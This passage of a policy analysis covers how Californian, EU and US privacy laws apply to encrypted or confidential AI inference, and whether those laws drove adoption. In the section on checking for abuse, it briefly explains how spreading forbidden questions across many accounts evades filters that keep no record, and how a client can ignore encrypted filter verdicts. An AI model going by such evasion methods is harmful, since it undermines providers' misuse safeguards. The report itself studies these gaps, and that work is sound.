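A business must assess the risks before it sells personal information, processes sensitive personal information, or starts certain other kinds of processing. The contents of messages are sensitive under the CCPA unless the business is the intended recipient. The retailer is the intended recipient of its support chats, so sorting them would not normally require an assessment. A chain that used the same model to analyse customers' questions about their prescriptions would need one, because health information is also sensitive.

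The risk assessment rules are the only part of the regulations that names private inference techniques. The assessment must record the safeguards that the business plans to use, and the regulations list examples that it "may consider", including "trusted execution environments, federated learning, homomorphic encryption, and differential privacy". (Federated learning trains a model without gathering the training data in one place.) *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, also describes these techniques as options. A business can therefore choose access controls and short retention instead, without explaining why it rejected homomorphic encryption.

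The stated goal of an assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing if the privacy risks outweigh the benefits, so a TEE can still affect the outcome by reducing the risks. A business that relies on a TEE must also revise its assessment within 45 days of a material change, including one that makes a safeguard less effective. The publication of an attack such as DDRop could arguably count as such a change.

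For processing that began before 2026 and continues, the assessment is due by 31 December 2027. The business must send the CPPA summary information about its assessments by 1 April 2028 and review each one at least every three years. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full reports at any time, and the business then has 30 days to provide them.

### Automated decisions

Separate rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Businesses that use it must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify people in advance. In many cases, they must also let people opt out and explain to them how the technology reached its result.

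The retailer's sorting of chats is not such a decision. A lender that lets a model reject loan applications without human review is covered, even if the model runs under HE, because the rules depend on how the lender uses the output.

### Encrypted files and AI systems as personal information

California's legislature has been more explicit than the EU's about encrypted data. Its *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), known as AB 1008, added a list of formats in which personal information can exist, including "compressed or encrypted files", metadata, and AI systems that can output personal information.

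A provider that stores the retailer's encrypted chats therefore cannot argue that encryption by itself takes them outside the CCPA. But the bill only lists formats that personal information can take, and the basic test is still whether the information could reasonably be linked to a consumer or household, so a provider using HE might argue that it could never make that link. This argument is weaker than in Europe, where the GDPR's definition of personal data does not mention encrypted files.

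The part about AI systems drew more opposition. A coalition that included the industry group CCIA (2024) asked the governor to veto the bill, arguing that it would create uncertainty and did not define an AI system. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, a memo to the CPPA's board, had described the amendment as underlining existing law. The governor signed the bill in September 2024. Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, pointed out that the law leaves ambiguities about how the CCPA's rights apply to language models.

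Sorting the retailer's chats does not make them part of the model. If the provider trained the model on the chats and the model could then reproduce a customer's address, the model might contain personal information. The keys and values that providers cache after a request could also be personal information, since they are derived from the chat and the model can use them to write about the customer.

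### Deidentified information

The CCPA does not apply to deidentified information, meaning information that nobody could reasonably link to a particular consumer or use to infer something about one. The business that holds it must also meet three conditions:

1. It takes reasonable measures to prevent anyone from associating the information with a consumer or household.
2. It publicly commits not to reidentify the information, except to test whether its methods work.
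3. It requires any recipient, by contract, to follow the same rules.

Encrypted chats do not fit this definition well. The retailer has the key, so it can always link the chats to customers. The provider cannot link them and could make the public commitment, but it sends the encrypted results back to the retailer. To meet the third condition, the retailer would have to promise not to find out who made each complaint, which it usually needs to know to reply. If the retailer only wants a monthly count of complaints by type, the count is not personal information, but the chats used to produce it are.

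### Comparison with the GDPR

| Point | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Measures must suit the risk, with encryption as an example | Security must be reasonable, and the statute lists no measures |
| Data in use | Part of the risk that the client must assess | Not on the audit list, though an auditor may examine it |
| Provider improving its own service | Outside the client's instructions, the provider becomes a controller | Allowed within limits, even if the contract does not mention it |
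| Ciphertext held without the key | Disputed whether it is personal data for the provider | Encrypted files can be personal information |
| Telling people about a breach | Not required if the data is unintelligible to the intruder | Not required if the data was encrypted and the key is safe |
| Claims after a breach | For actual damage, and the controller must prove its security was adequate | $107 to $799 without proof of loss, but not for encrypted or redacted data |
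| Risk assessment | Names no private inference technique | Names TEEs and HE as possible safeguards |
| Sending data abroad | May require that the provider cannot read the data | No general restriction |

The retailer gains most from encryption in the row on claims, because the GDPR has no rule that excludes claims over encrypted data.

### Encryption exemptions in other US laws

Every US state has a breach notification law, and most of these laws exempt encrypted data if the key is safe. Federal law has similar exemptions for some industries. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which governs most US hospitals, requires them to notify patients only of breaches of "unsecured" health information. Guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services treats information as secured if the hospital encrypted it by methods that meet federal standards and the key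 has not leaked. The guidance notes that data in use can be vulnerable, but the encryption standards it lists are for storage and transmission. A US hospital that used HE or a TEE would therefore be less certain that a theft from the provider's memory was exempt.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies a similar rule to health apps and other companies that hold personal health records outside HIPAA. Its Safeguards Rule requires lenders and other non-bank financial companies to report to the FTC when someone acquires unencrypted information about at least 500 consumers without the consumers' authorisation. The rule treats encrypted information as unencrypted if the intruder also accessed the key.

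## Legal duties that encrypted inference leaves in place

Encryption helps under breach laws because they depend on whether a thief can read the stolen data, but most of the GDPR's other rules depend on what the client does with the data. Even if the hospital ran its summaries under HE and the provider could not read them, the hospital would still choose to process the letters, read the summaries and act on them, so it would keep nearly all of a controller's duties.

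### What the hospital owes its patients

The hospital needs a legal basis under Article 6 before it sends any letters. A public hospital would normally rely on its public task, and a private clinic on its contract with the patient. Because the letters contain health data, the hospital also needs an exception to the ban in Article 9, usually the one for medical care under the responsibility of staff bound by professional secrecy. Encrypting the letters does not provide a legal basis under Article 6 or an exception under Article 9.

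The ban can also cover data that is not sensitive. In a 2023 ruling against Meta, which the EDPB cites in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the CJEU held that the ban applies to a whole dataset if at least one item is sensitive and the company could not separate the items when it collected them together. If one customer in a thousand mentions an illness in a European retailer's support chats, the retailer may need an exception for all the chats, encrypted or not.

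Private companies can also rely on their legitimate interests, provided they need the data and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh their own. Extra safeguards can shift this balance in the company's favour, but the EDPB does not count measures that the law already requires. An insurer that runs its model in a TEE could count the TEE as an extra safeguard only if Article 32 did not already oblige it to use one.

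The hospital must also keep to the purpose for which it collected the data. It wrote the letters to treat patients, so if it later ran them through an encrypted model to find candidates for a drug company's trial, it would need to show that the new purpose was compatible with the old one or find a separate justification. Article 6(4) lists the factors to consider, including safeguards such as encryption. The hospital could therefore cite HE in its favour, though hiding the letters from the cloud provider does little to address a patient's objection to the trial.

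Patients have a right to know what the hospital does with their data, including why and on what legal basis it uses the data, who receives the data and how long the hospital keeps it. The EDPB wants information about AI to be understandable to ordinary people, so a notice that mentions only "secure, encrypted processing" would not be enough.

If a patient asks for a copy of her data, the hospital normally has one month to supply it, and the copy must include any summaries the hospital has kept. The hospital can answer because it holds the key, but the provider sees only ciphertext and cannot search its systems for her name. The hospital therefore needs its own record of which request contained whose letter.

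The hospital needs the same record to erase data. Patients often cannot make the hospital delete a medical record that the law requires it to keep, but they may be able to have a spare copy deleted, such as a letter that developers used to test the service. Destroying an encryption key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. But HE's evaluation keys are so large that a hospital would be unlikely to create a separate set for each patient, so it would have to ask the provider to delete an individual ciphertext by its request number.

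Personal data must also be accurate. If the summary omits a penicillin allergy, the hospital has created a false record, and a provider using HE cannot notice the error. HE may make such mistakes more likely, because it has so far worked only with small models, which tend to write worse summaries. A doctor still has to compare the summary with the letter.

Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A summary that a doctor reads is not such a decision. The hospital would come closer if a model ranked patients for places in a rehabilitation clinic and a clerk sent out offers in that order. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so the clerk's involvement might not take the ranking outside the article. The hospital would then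 need explicit consent or a specific law, because the ranking uses health data, and would have to give patients meaningful information about the logic of the ranking. Under HE, the provider could explain how the model works in general but could not examine one patient's case to find out why she ranked last.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would have restructured Article 22. The member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

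### Whether the developer trained the model lawfully

Private inference protects what the client sends to a model, but the model may already contain other people's data from its training. Developers in Europe usually rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for this training. The French regulator, CNIL, accepts that basis if the developer meets the conditions for it and provides enough safeguards (*Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests*, 2026).

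Much of the training data comes from web scraping, the automated copying of public web pages. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) tell developers to collect only what they need, and advise them to use reliable sources, record the date of the data and check the data before training. Developers may not have to inform people individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

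On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that training on private communications breaches the GDPR. Several technology companies had planned to train models on messages that their AI agents could reach through users' email and messaging accounts, but they have now promised the commission not to. If a patient forwards her discharge letter to her sister, and the sister connects an agent to her own inbox, the patient would probably never know that the agent had access to the letter. The hospital's choice of inference method has no effect on that copy.

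The hospital has to consider how any model it uses was trained. The EDPB expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check appropriately whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully to build it. The company should look at where the data came from, for example whether it came from a breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough for riskier uses. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires a declaration that the system complies with data protection law. Regulators may take this declaration into account but need not accept it as proof.

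A regulator that finds unlawful training can order the developer to erase part of the dataset, all of it or, if proportionate, the model itself. A hospital could then lose the model it depends on, even if it had encrypted every letter. The EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of using the model if the developer has made it truly anonymous. The GDPR would still apply to the letters.

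The EU member states' October 2026 position would keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and add an Article 88bis allowing companies to rely on legitimate interests, the usual legal basis, when they develop or operate AI. It would also let some health and other sensitive data remain in training sets. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), this exception covers only data that a company collected incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete it or, where that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A May 2026 draft, reported in Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, excluded data collected through prompts from the exception. If the final text includes that limit, developers could not use the exception for diagnoses that people type into a chatbot.

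Schrems's campaign group, noyb, attacked Article 88bis in *AI* (2026) as a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It reads the text as presuming that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, and argues that the safeguards only repeat existing duties. Under that reading, a developer would no longer have to show that its interest prevails. But Cornelißen thinks the balancing test would remain, and adds that the right to object would apply whatever legal basis a company used, which goes beyond the present rule. White reported that Lokke Moerel, who advises companies at Morrison & Foerster, also criticised the Commission's original proposals, arguing that they would create more issues than they simplified.

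Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Even if Article 88bis became law, a cloud provider would probably still need the hospital's permission to train on its letters, because a processor must follow its client's instructions.

### Personal data in the model's outputs

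A model can sometimes repeat its training data, so a summary of one patient's letter could, in principle, include a detail the model memorised about somebody else. The EDPB therefore considers that a model is not always anonymous, even though it consists only of numbers. A model tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, for example, is clearly not anonymous.

For other models, the EDPB sets two conditions. The likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even by accident. Regulators apply the GDPR's usual test of which means of identification are realistic, so a model that anyone can download needs stronger evidence than one that only a company's employees can access.

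Developers can test whether a model is anonymous by attacking it. In a membership inference attack, for example, the tester tries to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The EDPB warns that passing a test shows resistance only to that attack. A developer that cannot document its claim of anonymity may breach its duty to demonstrate compliance.

Filters on a model's outputs can catch some leaks, but under HE the hospital has to run them itself after decryption.

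Differential privacy tackles the problem during training. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006. It limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability, and M is partly random because it adds noise. ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and the smaller it is, the less the result can depend on one person. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

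Suppose an insurer thinks there is an even chance that a woman's discharge letter was in the training data. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, studying the finished model can raise the odds from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, a probability of 73%. With ε = 8, the odds could rise to 2,981:1, which is close to certainty.

In the usual method for neural networks, the developer calculates how each training example would change the model, caps the size of that change and adds random noise to the total before updating the model. The noise tends to make the model less accurate, especially on rare cases. The developer must also decide whether to protect each letter or each patient. If each letter is protected with ε = 1, the guarantee for a patient with eight letters weakens to ε = 8.

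The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques that regulators should look for, but sets no value for ε. Differential privacy does not hide prompts, since a provider that runs a differentially private model in the ordinary way still has each prompt in memory as plaintext. A hospital that trained a model on its own letters and then ran it in someone else's cloud might want differential privacy for the training letters and encrypted inference for the prompts.

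### Logs under the AI Act

Some rules make companies record more about how they use AI. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Both the system's developer and the organisation using it must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law in force since July has postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, according to Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

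A tool that decides which emergency patients to treat first is on the high-risk list, but one that only shortens discharge letters is unlikely to be high-risk. Software that counts as a medical device may fall under the later deadline. If a tool is high-risk, the hospital would need to record how it used the system.

The Act does not generally require logs to contain every prompt in full. Its logging rules are most specific for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where the logs must include the input data that led to a match. For other systems, a log could record the time, the model version, the user and any errors. A hospital using HE can create this log before it encrypts the letter, and software in a TEE can encrypt its log with the hospital's key. Private inference is therefore compatible with logging, though the hospital takes on more of the work. If the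 hospital copies letters into the log, it must protect that health data too.

### Checking for abuse without keeping content

Providers have their own reasons to read prompts. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. Anthropic, as described above, compares many requests to find attacks that no single prompt reveals. A private service has to do both without a store of readable conversations.

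With a TEE, the provider can run a filter next to the model that checks each request and reply in protected memory, blocks what the rules forbid and deletes the text. The filter can then send out a short signal, such as an account number and a category of misuse. If one account triggers 20 warnings in a day, the provider can suspend it without seeing what the user wrote. Attaching a sample of the text to the signal would reveal what the user wrote, but the provider can let outsiders check for this by fixing the permitted log entries in advance and publishing the software, as Apple does.

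The provider cannot review past requests. If a filter mistakes a letter about a morphine overdose for a request to harm someone, no reviewer at the provider can read the letter and lift the block unless the hospital sends a copy. The provider also has no collection of past attacks to use in improving its filters. An attacker who spreads 500 versions of a forbidden question across 50 accounts sends only ten from each, and a filter that keeps no record of requests will not connect them. The TEE could hold recent prompts in protected memory and compare them, but it would then be keeping content, if only briefly, and a hardware flaw would expose more of it.

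HE leaves the provider with even less ability to prevent misuse, because only the client can decrypt a filter's verdict, and a dishonest client would ignore it. The provider can still verify who its clients are, limit how many requests they send and restrict which models they can use. These controls may be enough for a model that only sorts complaints, since it is of little use to a criminal, but they would be poor protection for a model that could help someone write malware.

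US providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about, but federal law does not require them to search for it. A provider that cannot see the content will usually have nothing to report.

### Court orders to preserve records

Courts can also override a provider's promise to delete data. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement over its use of their articles, and they wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. In May 2025, the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

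The order covered consumer ChatGPT conversations, including deleted chats, and content sent through OpenAI's API. OpenAI said at the time that the order did not affect business clients with zero data retention. For European users, the order conflicted with the GDPR's rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data is not enforceable in the EU on its own authority, but a US company that defies a US court faces penalties at home.

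OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York recorded in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving the output of certain accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). In October 2025, the publishers were still demanding a set of user data from April to September of that year, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

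In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. She found that OpenAI had not explained how this would endanger users' privacy when a protective order already restricted use of the logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). A district judge upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. The sample was less than one percent of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

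In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). As of 2 November, the court had still not ruled on the main copyright questions, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

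An ordinary provider can comply with an order like this by switching off deletion, and the hospital might learn of it only from the news. With a TEE that stores nothing, the provider would have to install new software that saves the letters, and a client that checks the attestation could notice the change and stop sending data. With HE, the provider could preserve only ciphertext.

A court can still order the hospital to produce records, because the hospital has the key and the original letters. A patient who sued over a wrong dose could request the prompt, the summary and the name of the model version that wrote it. If the provider kept nothing readable, the hospital's records would be the only evidence of what the model wrote.

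## Whether privacy law has driven adoption

A hospital that buys private inference keeps nearly all its legal duties, so a wish to comply with the law is not an obvious reason to buy it. Vendors nevertheless present the GDPR and the CCPA as reasons to do so. Three sorts of evidence could show whether the laws have had this effect:

- Timing: adoption should rise after a law takes effect or regulators tighten it.
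- Stated reasons: companies that built or bought private inference should name the law as a cause. Their public explanations are also marketing, so they count for less than what the companies do.
- Comparisons: organisations that a law covers should adopt the technology faster than similar ones that it does not cover. This is the best evidence, because both groups see the same new products and prices.

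The timing offers little evidence that privacy laws drove adoption. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and the CCPA since 2020, but Apple and Microsoft announced their confidential AI services in 2024, and Meta followed in 2025. Nvidia announced its first GPU with a confidential mode, the H100, in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The services came sooner after the hardware and the growth in demand for chatbots than after the laws.

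The laws could still have created a demand that nobody could meet at the time. Corrales Compagnucci, Meszaros and colleagues (2019), writing 19 months after the GDPR took effect, asked in *Homomorphic Encryption* whether HE was the "Holy Grail" for legal compliance in the pharmaceutical and healthcare sector, and noted that the technology was still in the early stages of development. Seven years later, HE is still too slow to summarise a hospital's letters.

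### What most clients buy instead

Most clients that want to limit what a provider does with their data rely on contract terms and account settings. The table lists the common ones and the legal duties they help to meet.

| Term or setting | What providers offer in late 2026 | Duty it helps to meet | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on client data | Standard for business clients of the large providers | Use the data only as the client instructs (GDPR) or for the purposes in the contract (CCPA) | Read prompts while the model runs |
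| Short or zero retention | OpenAI keeps abuse logs for up to 30 days and grants zero retention on approval. Anthropic's default for its most capable models is at least 30 days | Keep data no longer than necessary | Read prompts while the model runs |
| Regional processing | OpenAI has dedicated EU and US addresses. Microsoft keeps samples for abuse review in the client's geography | Avoid or limit transfers out of the EU | Read prompts in that region, and hand over data if US law compels it |
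| Client-held storage keys | Available for some kinds of stored data. Anthropic is preparing a scheme for its abuse logs | Secure stored copies, and avoid having to notify people if someone steals them | Read prompts while the model runs |

None of these makes inference private, but they usually satisfy the contract duties in both laws. A provider can promise in writing everything that Article 28 of the GDPR requires the contract to contain. It can also offer the same terms to every client, for every model, without changing how the model runs.

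Private inference does not replace this paperwork under the EDPB's draft guidelines or California law, so the hospital would have to negotiate the usual terms and then pay for the private service as well.

The extra computing is a small part of that cost if the service uses a TEE. The extra GPU time for the hospital's 1,000 letters a day would cost about $1.10 a day at $3 an hour, even at the largest slowdown in the published tests. Other costs are larger. The hospital has to find a provider that runs a suitable model in a TEE, or run one itself, and someone has to check the attestation and explain it to the data protection officer. Even *GDPR Compliance with Confidential Computing in the AI Era* (2025), from the industry's Confidential Computing Consortium, lists new hardware, attestation infrastructure and staff training among the upfront costs.

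In the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's retention rule, which removed the usual terms, regulated companies raised legal and confidentiality concerns. Those concerns led Anthropic and OpenAI to redesign their logging, but not to hide prompts from their own machines.

The usual terms fail when a rule depends on whether the provider can read the data. This is true of transfers to countries with excessive surveillance powers, the Swiss commissioners' position on public bodies, and the US rule on bulk data. Even then, a client can often choose a provider in another country, which is simpler than changing how the model runs. European hospitals also have less need for an alternative as long as the EU–US Data Privacy Framework remains in force.

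### Why companies say they built private inference

Apple's 2024 description of Private Cloud Compute gives engineering and consumer-trust reasons for the system that would apply even in a country with no privacy law. iPhones process many AI requests on the device, where Apple cannot see them, and Apple wanted to give larger requests similar protection in the cloud. Apple argues that users cannot verify a conventional provider's privacy promises, and it presents published software and attestation as the remedy.

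Meta had a similar problem with WhatsApp. It had told users for years that nobody outside a chat, including WhatsApp, could read their messages. Summarising unread messages with an ordinary cloud model would have broken that promise, so Meta built Private Processing for its AI features. Google introduced its own system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, and likewise described it as bringing the privacy of on-device processing to larger models in the cloud.

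The order in which these services launched also suggests that European privacy law was not the main reason for building them. Apple first released its AI features, including those that use Private Cloud Compute, in the United States in October 2024. iPhone users in the EU had to wait until the following spring, a delay that Apple blamed on the EU's competition rules. Meta launched WhatsApp's message summaries in the United States first as well. Both companies therefore started in a country without a general federal privacy law. They may still have had European regulators in mind, since a global company tends to design a system once for all its markets.

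Microsoft's stated reason for offering confidential inferencing is the most closely tied to law, because it markets the service to businesses that handle sensitive or regulated data. But the service covered only one speech model and was still in preview in 2026. If many regulated clients had been demanding it, Microsoft would probably have extended it to its popular language models by then.

Some companies also use TEEs to protect the model. A developer that rents out its model on another company's servers risks losing the weights, which can be expensive to produce, and Nvidia's attestation flow helps it guard against this. Anthropic's 2025 research on confidential inference aimed to protect both its model weights and its users' data. Neither the GDPR nor the CCPA requires a company to protect its weights, so this motive would exist without those laws. It could also help spread private inference,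 since a provider that has already paid for confidential hardware to protect its model can hide prompts at little extra cost.

Competition is harder to separate from the promises to users. Apple sells privacy as a reason to buy its phones, and it can advertise its advantage over rivals that offer weaker protection. Privacy law may contribute indirectly by making customers more aware of what companies do with their data, but companies' explanations don't provide a way to measure that influence.

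### When encryption earned US hospitals an exemption

The best evidence that a legal reward can change behaviour comes from hospitals' use of encryption, an older technology. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, followed 4,325 US hospitals from 2005 to 2008, while many states were passing laws requiring organisations to tell people about data breaches. Some of these laws exempted encrypted data even if the thief had the key. Others exempted it only if the key was safe, or had no explicit exemption. An annual survey recorded whether each hospital used encryption.

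The two economists also tested their result using states that left hospitals out of their breach laws because federal medical privacy rules already covered them. An exemption for encrypted data gave hospitals in those states no benefit, so it should not have changed what they did.

| State's breach law | Hospitals using encryption before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Covers hospitals, blanket exemption | 38% | 52% |
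| Covers hospitals, no blanket exemption | 50% | 54% |
| Leaves hospitals out, blanket exemption | 47% | 54% |
| Leaves hospitals out, no blanket exemption | 50% | 58% |

Where the law covered hospitals, their use of encryption rose by 14 percentage points with a blanket exemption and by 4 points without one. Miller and Tucker take this difference of about 10 points as evidence that the exemption increased encryption. Where the law did not cover hospitals, encryption rose no more in states with an exemption than in states without one, as they expected.

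Hospitals in the first group started well behind and ended roughly level with the rest, so some of their gain may have been catching up. The survey did not measure how much data each hospital encrypted. Even so, the comparison suggests that organisations are more likely to encrypt data when a law spares them a specific cost in return.

The hospitals could buy ordinary encryption software, typically for data on disks, and use it with their existing systems. Under today's laws, a client can get a similar reward if its provider computes on ciphertext, but a hospital often cannot buy the model it wants in a version that runs on ciphertext.

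Miller and Tucker also found that encryption did not reduce publicised data losses. In a typical year, 1.9% of hospitals had such a loss. Hospitals with encryption were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one than similar hospitals without it, and the estimate rose to 1.5 points when they used the exemptions to isolate the effect of adopting encryption. The increase came from lost equipment and fraud by employees. In 2006, a thief took a nurse's laptop containing the records of 28,400 patients of a Detroit hospital, and the nurse had kept the encryption username and password with it.

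The economists cautiously suggest that staff may take less care when they believe the data is safe, and that hospitals that encrypt for a legal benefit may do it less thoroughly than those that want to protect patients. Their data covers only losses that became public, and encryption may still have limited the harm when a disk was stolen. A TEE bought to satisfy an auditor could fail in a similar way if nobody checks its attestation.

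### How firms responded to the GDPR

The closest equivalent for the GDPR is a study of cloud use, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024). It uses records from one of the largest cloud companies to compare about 16,300 firms that used only European data centres with about 16,400 that used only American ones, allowing for differences in industry and earlier cloud use. Before the GDPR, storage and computing followed similar trends in both groups.

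Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and used 15% less computing. Storage may have grown in both places, but more slowly in Europe, so the gap does not mean that European firms deleted a quarter of their data. The result held for firms that used only one cloud company and for start-ups, which rarely have their own servers, so the firms had probably not moved their data elsewhere. The economists estimate that the GDPR made data 22% more expensive to use but raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of most firms' costs.

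The firms' measurable response to the GDPR was therefore to hold less data. This fits the law's principle of data minimisation and is usually cheaper than protecting the same data with new technology. The fall in computing also makes it unlikely that many firms had turned to HE. If a firm had moved a thousandth of its computing to a method that takes 12,000 times as long, its total computing would have risen about thirteenfold.

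The study by Demirer and colleagues could not detect a move to trusted execution environments (TEEs), because TEEs add little computing. The researchers had no data on what information the firms held or how they protected it, and they excluded multinational companies, which are among the most likely buyers of private inference. Their main results end in March 2020, before companies began sending large amounts of text to cloud language models. One of the four economists works for Microsoft Research, though the result does not obviously favour a cloud company.

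Firms in countries whose regulators had a reputation for strictness cut data storage by about six percentage points more than firms elsewhere in the EU, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. A quarter of the 1,730 publicly reported fines in the study's data were under €2,000, which suggests that enforcement may worry small firms less than vendors imply. A clinic that compares its likely fine with the cost of a new system may reasonably settle for good passwords and short data retention periods.

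### Patents for privacy technology

Researchers have also studied whether privacy laws affect invention, since companies should file more patents on HE and similar techniques if the laws create a market for them. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) uses applications to the European Patent Office to compare the EU with the United States and other countries before and after the GDPR. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Innovation* (Klausing) studies the CCPA by comparing US counties by how many of their companies had branches in California. *Privacy Regulation and Data Processing Innovation* (Klausing and Cheng, 2025) extends that work. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) examines AI patents from 57 countries.

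| Study | Law and period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tomić and Dragičević | GDPR, applications since 1977 | Privacy patents fell relative to other countries, but high-quality ones increased |
| Klausing | CCPA, April 2017 to September 2023 | Privacy-technology patents fell by about 4% and data-processing patents by about 13%, relative to less affected counties |
| Klausing and Cheng | CCPA | Both kinds fell, and invention became more concentrated in places with an established IT sector |
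| Frey and colleagues | GDPR, 2010 to 2021 | Firms more exposed to the EU filed more patents on AI methods that need little data and fewer on data-hungry ones |

*Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review of the economic research by Martin and von Grafenstein, describes one study with a contrary finding. In that study, the GDPR led to more research and patents on compliance-related technology, while the total number of patents did not change. The findings may differ partly because the two teams counted different things. Klausing searched for terms such as "homomorphic encryption" and "differential privacy", and a broader definition of compliance technology would include many products that do not hide data from a cloud provider.

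The Californian percentages are rough because many counties had no such patents in a given month. Patents also appear well after the research behind them, so some work prompted by a 2020 law may have come too late to count. Klausing suggests that patents may also have fallen because companies began to buy privacy tools instead of developing their own. If so, adoption could have risen at the same time. Patents are therefore weak evidence about how many companies use private inference, though they do count against the idea that the CCPA caused a surge in invention.

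Tomić and Dragičević link the European result to funding. The EU paired its AI rules with the Chips Act, a €43 billion semiconductor programme, and its climate rules with a large investment plan, but it provided no comparable funding for privacy technology alongside the GDPR. The EU outperformed the United States in green and AI patents over the same years. Three policies are too few to prove that funding made the difference, but the comparison suggests that a government that wanted faster HE would gain more by funding research than by relying on Article 32.

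### What developers and businesses report

*From Regulation to Engineering* (Ayalon, Toch and colleagues, 2026), the newest survey of practitioners, is also evidence that the law can influence the people who build software. It analysed answers collected in mid-2020 from 156 developers in the United States. Developers who thought the GDPR had made a difference at work also reported more privacy practices, such as restricting access to personal data. The employer accounted for part of this link. These developers were more likely to say that their management took privacy seriously, and developers who said so had more favourable attitudes to privacy.

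The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show which came first. A company that already cared about privacy may have paid more attention to the GDPR. The developers also described their own behaviour, and the practices were ordinary design choices, not private inference.

Other studies that Ayalon and colleagues summarise point to obstacles inside companies. Prybylo and colleagues surveyed 362 members of software teams in 23 countries and found that an organisation's culture influenced its privacy practices more than local law did. Klymenko and colleagues interviewed 16 privacy professionals and found that companies depended on a few people with both legal and technical knowledge. Without them, lawyers and developers did not agree on what the GDPR's "technical measures" meant. In a laboratory study by Horstmann and colleagues, most of the 30 professional developers wrote code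 that did not comply with the GDPR, even when the researchers reminded them about privacy and gave them access to an expert.

These findings matter for attestation because it is unfamiliar. A hospital's lawyer may know that Article 32 refers to the state of the art without knowing what a TEE is, while the developer may understand TEEs but not Article 32. A no-training clause avoids this problem because the lawyer can read it and the developer has nothing to build.

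German business surveys are more negative. In 2019, 35% of firms told the economic research institute ZEW that the GDPR had complicated innovation, and fewer than 5% said it had helped, according to Martin and von Grafenstein. In annual surveys since 2020 by Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, at least 56% of firms have blamed the GDPR for projects that failed or never began. Bitkom lobbies on data protection law, so its numbers should be treated with more caution than ZEW's. In 2024, 52% of Bitkom's respondents said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, while 24% of firms in a ZEW survey of the information economy said the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI.

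Martin and von Grafenstein identify one industry that the GDPR clearly created. Companies had to record consents, track where data went and answer people's requests about their data, so they bought software for these tasks, and much of the new business went to American firms. The GDPR directly requires these records and responses, which are hard to produce by hand. It does not similarly require that a company's cloud provider be unable to read its data.

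### The case that regulation drives adoption

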